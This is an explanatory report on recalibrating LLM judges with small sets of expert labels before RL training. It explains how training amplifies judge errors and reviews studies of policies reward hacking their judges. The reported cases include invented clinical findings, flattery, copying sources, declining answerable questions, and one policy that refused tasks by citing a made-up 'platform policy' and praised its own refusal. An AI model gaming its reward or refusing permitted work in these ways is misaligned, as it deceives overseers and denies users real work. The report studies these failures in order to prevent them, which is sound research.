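# Recalibrating an LLM judge with a small set of expert labels before training against it

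## What recalibrating a judge means, and where it comes in training

Developers often train a language model using a second language model, called the judge, which scores or compares the first model's outputs. These judgments serve as the training reward. Developers use a judge because experts such as physicians or lawyers cannot review the many thousands of outputs that a training run produces. But if the judge overrates some kind of output, the model learns to produce more of it, which researchers call reward hacking. Recalibrating the judge means having experts label a small number of outputs and using those labels to change the judge's scores. In this report, recalibration happens before the model trains against those scores.

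Suppose a company wants to train a model to draft clinical notes from consultation transcripts. The starting model is the base model, and it becomes the policy once training begins to change it. A judge scores every draft, but a physician has time to score only 40. The physician's scores are the expert labels. A draft's true reward is the score the physician would give it, which the company knows only for those 40.

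Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Qwen3-4B drafted notes from a public collection of doctor–patient conversations, and the larger Qwen3-8B scored them for completeness. Physicians could not review thousands of notes, so a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the labels instead. The judge's rubric (the written criteria in its instructions) gave credit for documented vital signs, so the judge overrated notes containing plausible vital signs that nobody had mentioned in the consultation.

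### How a judge scores, and how the score trains a model

The simplest judge returns one number for the whole note, say from 0 to 100. Many current judges instead use a rubric and return true or false for each criterion. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual way to turn those verdicts into a reward, which is to add up the weights of the criteria that the output meets and divide by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the main complaint, 3 for the medication list, 2 for a follow-up plan, and minus 4 for any invented finding. A note with the main complaint, the medication list and an invented finding, but no follow-up plan, scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4 if the judge catches the invented finding. A judge can also return the probability that the physician would accept a note, or compare two notes and pick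 the better one.

Whether a judge scores answers or compares them affects how much information it provides. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, so two answers to the same prompt very often tied. On 7,000 pairs, asking for a direct comparison instead cut ties from 60% to 4%. The judge also captured 61% of the possible gain from picking the better answer, up from 21%, though some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both figures.

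Two training methods recur in this field. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the policy write several answers to one prompt and compares their scores. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

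Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four drafts of one note score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four score 0.6, every advantage is 0 and the transcript provides no training signal. Ties therefore weaken the signal, and Zhang and colleagues found that rating each criterion from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts did.

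Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, learns from pairs. For each transcript the developer takes a preferred and a rejected note, often by letting the judge choose, and trains the policy to favour the preferred one more strongly than the base model does. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

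where π_θ is the policy, π the base model, y⁺ the preferred note, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In its plain form, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, DPO gives every pair equal weight. It uses the order of the two scores and discards the distance between them. The judge also does all its work before training starts, whereas under GRPO it scores fresh outputs throughout.

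Both methods hold the policy near the base model. The quantity they aim to maximise is the average reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[r(x)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

Here μ is the policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over outputs the policy produces, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes them than the base model did. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows when the policy often writes things that the base model almost never wrote. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A large β means a weak penalty and a policy that can travel far in pursuit of reward, and the judge's errors then grow exponentially in their effect. (Papers on DPO usually write β for the penalty's weight, which is 1/β here.)

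### The three-step protocol

Dandapanthula and colleagues set out the procedure in three steps.

1. Choose which outputs to label, by fixing a query distribution from which to draw them, and have the experts score them.
2. Use the labels to turn the judge's score into a corrected reward.
3. Train the base model against the corrected reward.

In the clinic, the physician scores 40 drafts and the developers compare those scores with the judge's. They then recalibrate the judge by fitting a correction curve, rewriting its instructions or retraining its weights. In the clinical experiment, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the rubric after seeing eight labelled notes with both sets of scores. The note-writing model began training only after that. The natural choice is to have the expert label ordinary drafts from the base model (base-model samples). The experiment's main proposal, envelope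 sampling, instead draws drafts from a distribution weighted towards outputs that training might come to favour.

The protocol competes with three other ways of using the experts' time. One is to skip the judge and train on expert labels alone. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried this on two tasks, short stories and plans for AI safety experiments, with stronger Claude models standing in for the human expert. It worked well, raising the expert's score by 39 points on the stories and 18 on the plans, but it took on the order of 100,000 labels. A physician who spent ten minutes on each note would need more than 16,000 hours to label that many. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent.

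Using the judge uncorrected takes no expert time, but in the same two tasks it recovered 8% and 39% of the gain that expert labels had produced. Even these figures overstate how well it works without experts, because Ye and Benton used expert scores to find where each run began to go wrong and took the model from just before that point. Within a few hundred training steps, the runs reached overoptimisation, where the judge's score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

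The older remedy is iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which Anthropic was already using in 2022. After each round of training, people compare fresh outputs from the latest model, and the developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons before the next round. Each round needs a new batch of labels and another training run. The three-step protocol needs only one of each, but developers have to predict before training where the judge will fail. A middle option is to relabel at intervals during a single run.

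### Random and systematic error

A judge's scores can contain two kinds of error, which need different treatment. One is random error, which changes each time the judge scores the same response. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges gave inconsistent scores when asked to rate the same response ten times. Averaging reduces this error, which is why Ye and Benton averaged three or six scores per output. Random error slows training, but it doesn't push the policy in a consistent direction.

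A judge's systematic error is the same every time it scores a given kind of output, so repeated scoring doesn't remove it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but a lot of bias. If so, a few dozen expert labels are a poor substitute for the many labels a judge can produce, but a good way to find out which direction the judge errs in.

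Several common systematic errors have names. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured some of them in five models from 2024 and 2025, using pairs of answers that a fair judge would call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for one version minus the share for the other, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the same version always wins.

- **Answer order.** A judge comparing two answers may favour whichever comes first, though in Soumik's tests this effect had almost vanished, at 0.04 or less.
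- **Length.** Many judges give longer answers higher scores whatever their quality: the bias was 0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer.
- **Formatting.** Four of the five judges strongly favoured text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content, by 0.40 to 0.76.
- **Leniency.** Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, checked 14 models against human labels of feedback on students' programs, and found that most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid.
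- **Agreement with the user.** A judge may reward an answer for confirming what the user already believes, even when the user is wrong; the usual word is sycophancy.

Leniency is easy to miss because only about 7.5% of the feedback in that study was invalid, so a judge with those rates would still be right about 91% of the time. How much leniency harms training depends on its form. If a judge adds the same ten points to every note, GRPO removes them when it subtracts the group average. But if the judge passes sound and faulty notes alike, GRPO has no reward signal that separates them.

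### Calibration and ranking

"Calibration" also has a narrower, statistical meaning. A judge is statistically calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the outputs to which it gives probability 0.8 turn out to be acceptable. This differs from ranking outputs correctly. Suppose two judges each estimate the probability that the physician will accept a note, for four drafts from each of two consultations.

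Judge A is calibrated but ranks poorly:

| Consultation | Judge's probabilities | Physician's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check-up | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | yes, yes, yes, no |
| Complicated case | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | yes, no, no, no |

Judge B ranks perfectly but is miscalibrated:

| Consultation | Judge's probabilities | Physician's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check-up | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.90 | yes, yes, yes, no |
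| Complicated case | 0.95, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 | yes, no, no, no |

The standard measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, we sort outputs into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share that experts accepted, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Judge A's error is zero. Judge B's scores average 0.925, but the physician accepted only half the notes, so its error is 0.425 when all eight notes are in one bin. Yet Judge B is the better judge to train against with GRPO, because Judge A gives all four drafts of each consultation the same score.

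Real judges partly share Judge A's fault. In Landesberg's main test, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference labels was 0.47 overall but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts where all the answers were good or all were bad, and this agreement doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

Correcting a judge's scale does not by itself improve its ranking. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compared 17 statistical calibration methods on judges' scores. Fourteen of them brought the scores significantly closer to the human ones, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. Calibration could hardly improve Judge A's ranking, because no curve fitted to the scores can separate two notes that have the same score.

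The scale of a judge's scores still matters when training uses the size of the reward. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) describes a judge that ranked code samples much as a human rater did but scored the gap between the better and the worse kind 2.8 times as large. The comparison rests on one rater and 20 pairs, so the figure is rough. In the penalised objective above, multiplying every reward by 2.8 makes the penalty 2.8 times weaker relative to the reward, and the policy would move much further from the base model than its developers intended. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels a uniform stretch, but not one that affects some outputs more than others.

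### Checking a judge for a benchmark and for training

Most checks of judges are for evaluation, where a developer wants to report how good a finished model is. The outputs are then fixed, and a few labels can help a lot. Jain and colleagues used human labels on five models' feedback to correct their judges' leniency. Their estimates of how much of a model's feedback was valid were then off by at most 1.2%. Their method assumes that a judge's error rates stay about the same from one model to the next.

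Training undermines that assumption because it shifts the outputs the judge has to score toward ones that score higher. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports policies that reached strong results by learning to write adversarial outputs, which also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with its own judge. Accuracy on a fixed set of outputs also doesn't reliably predict how useful a judge will be for training. When Zhang and colleagues switched the judge GPT-OSS-20B from true-or-false verdicts to ratings, it agreed less often with a panel of three stronger models in all four settings, but the policies trained against it did better in seven of eight comparisons.

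In the clinical experiment, 1.6% of the base model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. If the physician's 40 drafts come from that model, there is a slightly better than even chance that none of them has this fault. Missing it hardly matters for a report on the base model's quality, because the fault is so rare. But training a policy against the same judge can reinforce the fault and make it more common.

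## How training magnifies a judge's small errors

Training can take a fault from 1% of the base model's outputs to nearly all of the trained model's. How far the fault spreads depends on how rare it was initially, how much the judge overrates it, and how strongly training optimises for the judge's score. For an idealised training run, a short formula gives the exact share of outputs with the fault.

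### The ideal result of training

The objective of training, J(μ), is the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence of the policy μ from the base model π, where β is again the optimisation pressure. Of all possible policies, exactly one achieves the highest value of J:

$$\pi_r(x) = \frac{\pi(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here π(x) is the probability that the base model writes output x, r(x) is the reward for x, and π_r(x) is the probability that the ideally trained model writes x. The formula multiplies each π(x) by e^(βr(x)), where e is about 2.718, then divides by the total of these products, Z, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call the result an exponential tilt of the base model.

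To see why no other policy does better, we can rewrite the objective using π_r:

$$J(\mu) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second subtracts a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when μ equals π_r. Dandapanthula and colleagues note that the standard form of RLHF has this solution, as does DPO under its usual assumptions about how preferences arise.

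Z cancels when we compare two outputs, say a bad one b and a good one g:

$$\frac{\pi_r(b)}{\pi_r(g)} = \frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(g)}\; e^{\beta\,(r(b)-r(g))}$$

So only differences in reward matter, and adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. But each point by which the judge scores b above g multiplies the ratio by e^β, which is about 7 at β = 2, 55 at β = 4 and 2,981 at β = 8.

### A fault in one output out of a hundred

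Suppose the base model writes a bad output 1% of the time. An expert would give good outputs 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge gives good outputs 0 and bad ones +1. Let ε be the share of bad outputs from the base model (0.01), and γ the margin by which the judge scores bad outputs above good ones (1). After ideal training, the share of bad outputs is

$$\frac{\varepsilon e^{\beta\gamma}}{\varepsilon e^{\beta\gamma} + 1 - \varepsilon}$$

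| Optimisation pressure | Bad outputs after training on the judge's scores | Bad outputs after training on the expert's scores |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 7% | 0.14% |
| β = 4 | 36% | 0.02% |
| β = 8 | 97% | 0.0003% |

At β = 8, the judge's average score has risen from 0.01 to 0.97, while the average true reward has fallen from −0.01 to −0.97.

The KL penalty does little to stop this because it grows only with the logarithm of the change. If bad outputs start at 1 in 100, a policy that wrote nothing else would make them 100 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the penalty would be 4.6/β. At β = 2 that is 2.3 points, more than the one point the policy would gain from the judge, but at β = 8 it is less than 0.6. For the same reason, it helps little if bad outputs are rarer to begin with. They reach half of the total at β = 4.6 if they start at 1 in 100, and at β = 9.2, only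 twice the pressure, if they start at 1 in 10,000.

This judge would pass an average-error check on base-model samples. It is wrong by 2 points on 1% of them and exactly right on the rest, so its mean squared error is ε(1 + γ)² = 0.04. A judge that scored every output 0.2 points too high would have the same mean squared error but do no harm, because a constant offset cancels out. But on the outputs of the policy trained at β = 8, the original judge, with its scores unchanged, has a mean squared error of about 3.9.

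Outputs that share a fault don't all get the same score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that this can make a fault rarer under weak pressure and more common under strong pressure. Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user. The judge gives nine in ten of the flattering answers 0 and the tenth 2, while every other answer gets 0.5. Flattering answers average only 0.2, so training under weak pressure (β = 0.5) cuts them slightly, to 9%. Under strong pressure (β = 4), the few high-scoring ones dominate, and flattery rises to 82%. Someone who ran only a gentle trial could therefore conclude that training removes a fault that a longer run would spread.

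### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect before language models were common as judges. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

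$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)}$$

where d measures how far the policy has moved from the base model, and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. On this curve, a policy that travels about 2.7 times as far as the peak has lost everything it gained.

Later work found the same pattern in training without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve also fitted DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences serving as the true reward. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Length is a well-known way to exploit a judge, but correcting for it did not prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined the height of the peak. Across ten small reward models, the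 best gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. More labels of the same kind therefore raise the peak, but each further rise requires many times more of them.

All these experiments rely on a model to supply the "true" reward. A more recent study shows how that can mislead.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Researchers at Meta and Yale used a similar design with modern judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored about 164,000 outputs on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. The researchers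 then trained three small language models against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their score from the gold judge collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse, but did not prevent the collapse. Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept improving on the gold judge's scores too.

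The judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect, did not predict which would happen:

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, but never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | rose, then collapsed |
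| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

Adding a KL penalty did not help either. The researchers tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14B non-reasoning judge, and all the policies ended up hacking the judge. The formula suggests that even the largest weight was too small to prevent this. A weight of 0.1 means β = 10, at which a one-point lead in GRPO's rescaled reward multiplies an output's odds by about 22,000.

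The reasoning judges' success was partly an illusion. The researchers found that the best policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits, it refused, citing a "platform policy". It then wrote a false end-of-answer marker, praised its own refusal, and invented a policy that banned the request. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected followed this pattern. The gold judge gave the essay refusal 9 out of 9, even though it had been instructed to mark down text written to win a high score. Further changes to the instructions didn't fix the problem. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake and preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

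The reasoning judges had learned to reason like the gold judge, so they probably learned to make the same mistakes. The policy then found outputs that both overrated, so the gold score didn't reveal the problem. The same could happen in recalibration when a stronger model supplies the expert labels. If that model makes the same mistakes as the judge, its labels can't reveal them.

### Errors in applying a rubric, and errors in the rubric

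Rubrics break a judgment into small questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, tested whether this leaves less room for error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models checked the judges' verdicts.

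On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science ones. The researchers then looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly won credit in the previous 25 steps. Early in training, all three panel members rejected 39% of those credits in medicine and 63% in science. By the end, those rates had risen to 65% and 75%. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

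Training mostly multiplied errors that the judge was already making. The 53,447 wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size: the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something the answer never stated, or accepted a loosely related point. That mix hardly changed during training, which fits the exponential tilt, since the tilt makes existing outputs more common and never adds new ones. Labels collected before training could therefore reveal errors of this kind. The fake refusals in the Meta study may be harder to catch this way, because they became common only late in training.

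*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to meet the rubric's criteria even when the derivation or explanation was missing. The judge sometimes gave these responses high scores.

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues found this even with their stronger judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which summarises the case, reports that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the base model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, so the policy learned to include more. Ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. Labels that only check the judge's verdict on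 each criterion would miss this fault, because the verdicts are right, so the expert also has to score the answer as a whole.

### Faithful copying and needless refusals

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and answers from them, is another example. Developers often reward such a model for faithfulness, meaning that the documents support each statement in its answer. The model can satisfy that test perfectly by copying sentences from the documents, even if they don't answer the question. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that policies do learn to copy, and that common defences only move them to another exploit. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) compared four automatic checkers as rewards for a medical question-answering model. Whether the model could learn from a checker depended on the spread of the checker's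 scores during training, not on its accuracy on held-out data.

Training can also magnify a judge's undeserved low scores. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model earned 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". If a judge wrongly rejects nine in ten correct answers of some kind, those correct answers earn only 0.1 on average. Saying "I don't know" earns five times as much, so training pushes the model to decline questions it could have answered. A lenient judge has the opposite effect. One judge in the study accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained against it learned to answer everything.

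The true reward in most of these studies comes from another model, so it could be wrong too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoided this by using a task where an automatic checker could score every answer exactly. Training on the exact score for 150 steps raised that score from 0.731 to 0.871. Training the same model on a flawed version of the checker lowered the true score to 0.667, while the flawed checker's score was 0.940. With another flawed checker, 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from, and the true score drifted down to 0.714.

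### Where real training departs from the formula

Dandapanthula and colleagues call the exponential tilt a simplifying assumption, and real training departs from it in several ways. Most obviously, training stops early. Many developers use no KL penalty, which corresponds to an infinite β. The formula then predicts a policy that produces only the judge's highest-scoring output for each prompt. In practice, the policy changes a little at each step, so the number and size of the steps limit how far it moves.

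Exploration is a second limit. The formula raises the probability of every overrated output, however rare, but a real policy can only learn from outputs it writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that sometimes accepted an empty answer to a maths problem, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". One judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems. But the untrained policy produced such an answer only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, and 300 steps of GRPO led to no exploitation.

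To make exploitation possible, the researchers fine-tuned the policy to produce 14 such patterns at different rates. For each pattern, they multiplied how often the policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it, and predicted that the policy would first exploit the one with the highest product. The prediction was right in all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred. Picking the pattern that the judge accepted most often would have been right in only 6. In those runs, no pattern became more common unless it started with about two rewarded answers out of the 256 in each step. A fault as common as the invented vital signs in the clinical notes (1.6%) would appear about four times in 256 answers.

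In longer runs, the results moved towards the formula's prediction. The researchers planted two patterns in four further runs. The policy wrote one pattern more often, while the judge accepted the other more often. The more frequent pattern won at first in all four runs, but by step 300 the one the judge preferred had replaced it in three.

GRPO also applies more pressure to some prompts than to others, whereas the formula uses the same β for every prompt. An accepted answer's advantage is about +2.6 if the judge accepts only that answer in a group of eight, but about +0.6 if it accepts six. An exploit therefore gets the largest advantage on hard prompts, where honest attempts usually fail. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on problems that the base policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts.

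The optimiser is also imperfect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) attributes the gap between a trained model and the ideal tilt to limited data, limits on what the network can represent, and training that stops short of the best solution. A network can't adjust the probability of each output separately, so when training reinforces one note with invented vital signs, similar notes usually become more likely too.

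Other departures make training more dangerous than the stated β suggests. The KL penalty measures distance from a reference model, which some methods regularly replace with the latest policy. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a study of image generators, shows that the tilts then compound, so the effective β grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the example above, four rounds at β = 2 would have the same effect as one at β = 8, and bad outputs would rise to 97%, compared with 7% after a single round at β = 2.

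A policy can also find a strategy that works on the judge late in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the policies trained against reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly, probably because they had found such a strategy. A trial run of 300 steps would have ended well before the rapid improvement began.

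## Choosing which outputs the experts label

The simplest way to choose outputs is to draw them at random from the base model. But a small random sample often contains no example of a rare fault, even one that training would make common. Developers can instead draw from the judge-optimised model, whose outputs contain a lot of whatever the judge overrates most, but those samples can miss other errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues derived a query distribution, called the envelope, intended to catch both kinds of error.

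### Rare errors in base-model samples

If a fraction ε of the base model's outputs have a particular fault, the chance that n randomly sampled outputs all lack it is (1 − ε)^n. For a fault in 1% of outputs, a sample of 100 will contain no examples with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Experts would need to label about 300 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance that 100 labels miss it | Labels for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
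|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1.6% (the invented vital signs) | 20% | 186 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

The last column is close to 3/ε. Conversely, if n labelled outputs show no sign of a fault, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After forty clean drafts, a fault could therefore still appear in up to about 7% of the base model's notes. The clinical experiment used only eight labelled notes, and there is an 88% chance that eight base-model notes include none with three or more invented vital signs.

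The rarer a fault in the judge is, the more labels it takes to find and the more optimisation pressure it takes to exploit, but the number of labels grows much faster. Suppose the judge scores bad outputs one point above good ones. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is bad instead of 1 in 100, finding a bad one takes 100 times as many labels, but training needs only twice the optimisation pressure to make half of the outputs bad.

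Random samples also put most of the labels where the judge's accuracy matters least. Under the exponential tilt, an output that the judge scores r counts in proportion to e^(βr) towards the trained policy's average true reward, so errors among the top-scoring outputs affect that average most. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares judges that have the same distribution of scores but make mistakes on different outputs. When the judge reversed the order of the best outputs, the policy did acceptably under light training but collapsed with further training. A judge that ranked only the top 10% correctly produced a policy nearly as good as a perfect judge would, once training had moved the policy a moderate distance.

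One study took high-quality answers from stronger models and had GPT-4.1 add rubric criteria that distinguished the best two. On medical questions, this raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 22% to 34%, with GPT-4.1 also picking the winners. Answers from a stronger model can help a judge separate excellent work from good, but they are less likely to contain the policy's own faults, such as invented vital signs.

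Another way to find rare outputs is to sample from an altered version of the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled from a version steered towards harm and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to estimate how often the original model gave harmful answers. For finding a judge's errors, the obvious version to sample from is the judge-optimised model.

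### Errors that the judge-optimised model hides

Suppose 90% of the base model's notes are concise and 10% are padded. The physician gives a concise note 2 points and a padded one 1 point. The judge scores padded notes correctly but gives concise ones 0. After ideal training against this judge at β = 8, only 0.3% of the notes are concise. If the physician then labels 100 notes from the judge-optimised model, there is a 74% chance that none is concise. In that case the physician and the judge would agree on every note, and the developers would conclude that the judge needs no correction. Labelling even a few notes from the base model would almost certainly have revealed the error.

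Labelling outputs from the judge-optimised model can also miss an overrated output when the judge scores another one even higher. In one simulation by Dandapanthula and colleagues, four bad outputs together made up 1% of what a model wrote. The expert would score each of them −1, while the judge scored them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, the tilt favours the first over the second by a factor of e^6, about 400, so nearly every label goes to the first. If the developers correct that score and train again, the policy moves to the second, and about 98% of its outputs are still bad.

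Drawing half the labels from each model would handle both the concise notes and rare outputs that the judge overrates equally, but it would need about twice as many labels as the better source alone. In the simulation with four unequal scores, though, this mixture did no better than drawing all the labels from the judge-optimised model. Neither model often produced the bad outputs with middling scores.

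### A bound on the damage

To compare query distributions in general, we need to measure the harm a badly corrected judge does. Let h be the true reward and r the corrected reward, and let π_h and π_r be the models that ideal training produces from them. Let J be the training objective from the previous section (average reward minus the KL penalty), computed with the true reward. The regret, J(π_h) − J(π_r), is how much lower J is when the developers train on the corrected judge instead of the expert's own scores.

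For any query distribution ρ that covers everything the base model can write, the regret satisfies

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_r)\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\;\times\;\underbrace{\max_{t,\,x}\frac{\pi_{r_t}(x)}{\rho(x)}}_{\text{coverage factor}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h-r)}_{\text{remaining judge error}}$$

The remaining judge error is the variance of the gap between the expert's score and the corrected judge's, over outputs drawn from the query distribution ρ. It is a variance because a constant gap does no harm. The coverage factor compares how often a trained model would write an output with how often ρ draws it, in the worst case over all outputs. The comparison includes π_r, π_h and every model between them, trained on a blend of the two rewards, r_t = (1 − t)r + th.

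In the earlier example with β = 8, bad outputs rise from 1% to 97%. If the developers leave the judge as it is, base-model samples have a coverage factor of 97. The variance of the judge's error on those samples is only 0.04, but the bound is 4 × 97 × 0.04, or about 15 points. The actual regret is 1.5 points, so the bound is loose, but it explains how an error that looks tiny on base-model samples can still cause substantial regret.

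The proof uses a series of blended rewards that move gradually from r to h. The regret equals β/2 times a weighted average of the variance of h − r under the models corresponding to these blends. If none of these models produces any output more than C times as often as ρ draws it, the variance under each model is at most C times the variance under ρ, which gives the bound.

Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets use similar coverage conditions. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) points out that, with a KL penalty, the data need to cover only policies near the reference model, not every policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) centers on the observation that the penalty bounds the ratio between any optimal policy and the reference model. Base-model samples therefore always have a finite coverage factor, though it can be very large.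 If rewards span two points, the limit at β = 8 is e^16, or nearly 9 million.

### The envelope

The coverage factor depends on the true reward, which nobody knows before labelling. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward and the corrected reward both lie in a ball around the judge's score j, meaning a set of rewards that differ from it by a limited amount:

$$\mathcal{F}=\{\,j+u:\ \mathrm{SD}_{\pi_j}(u)\le M,\ \ \max u-\min u\le S\,\}$$

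The correction to the judge's score is u. M limits u's standard deviation over the outputs of the judge-optimised model π_j, and S limits the gap between u's largest and smallest values. Any weighted average of two rewards in the ball is also in the ball, so the ball contains the whole path used in the proof.

Developers can compare the corrected judge with the original on as many outputs as they like. But they usually can't verify that the true reward lies in the ball, because they would need the expert's scores for outputs that no expert has labelled.

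Given the ball, the worst-case coverage factor considers every model that training might produce from any reward in it. The envelope is the query distribution that makes this factor as small as possible. To construct it, we find the highest probability that any of these models gives to each output, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$\rho^*(x)=\frac{\bar\pi(x)}{Z},\qquad \bar\pi(x)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\pi_f(x),\qquad Z=\sum_y\bar\pi(y)$$

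Suppose training could produce only two models, and there are only three possible outputs:

| Output | Model A | Model B | Higher of the two | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Padded note | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
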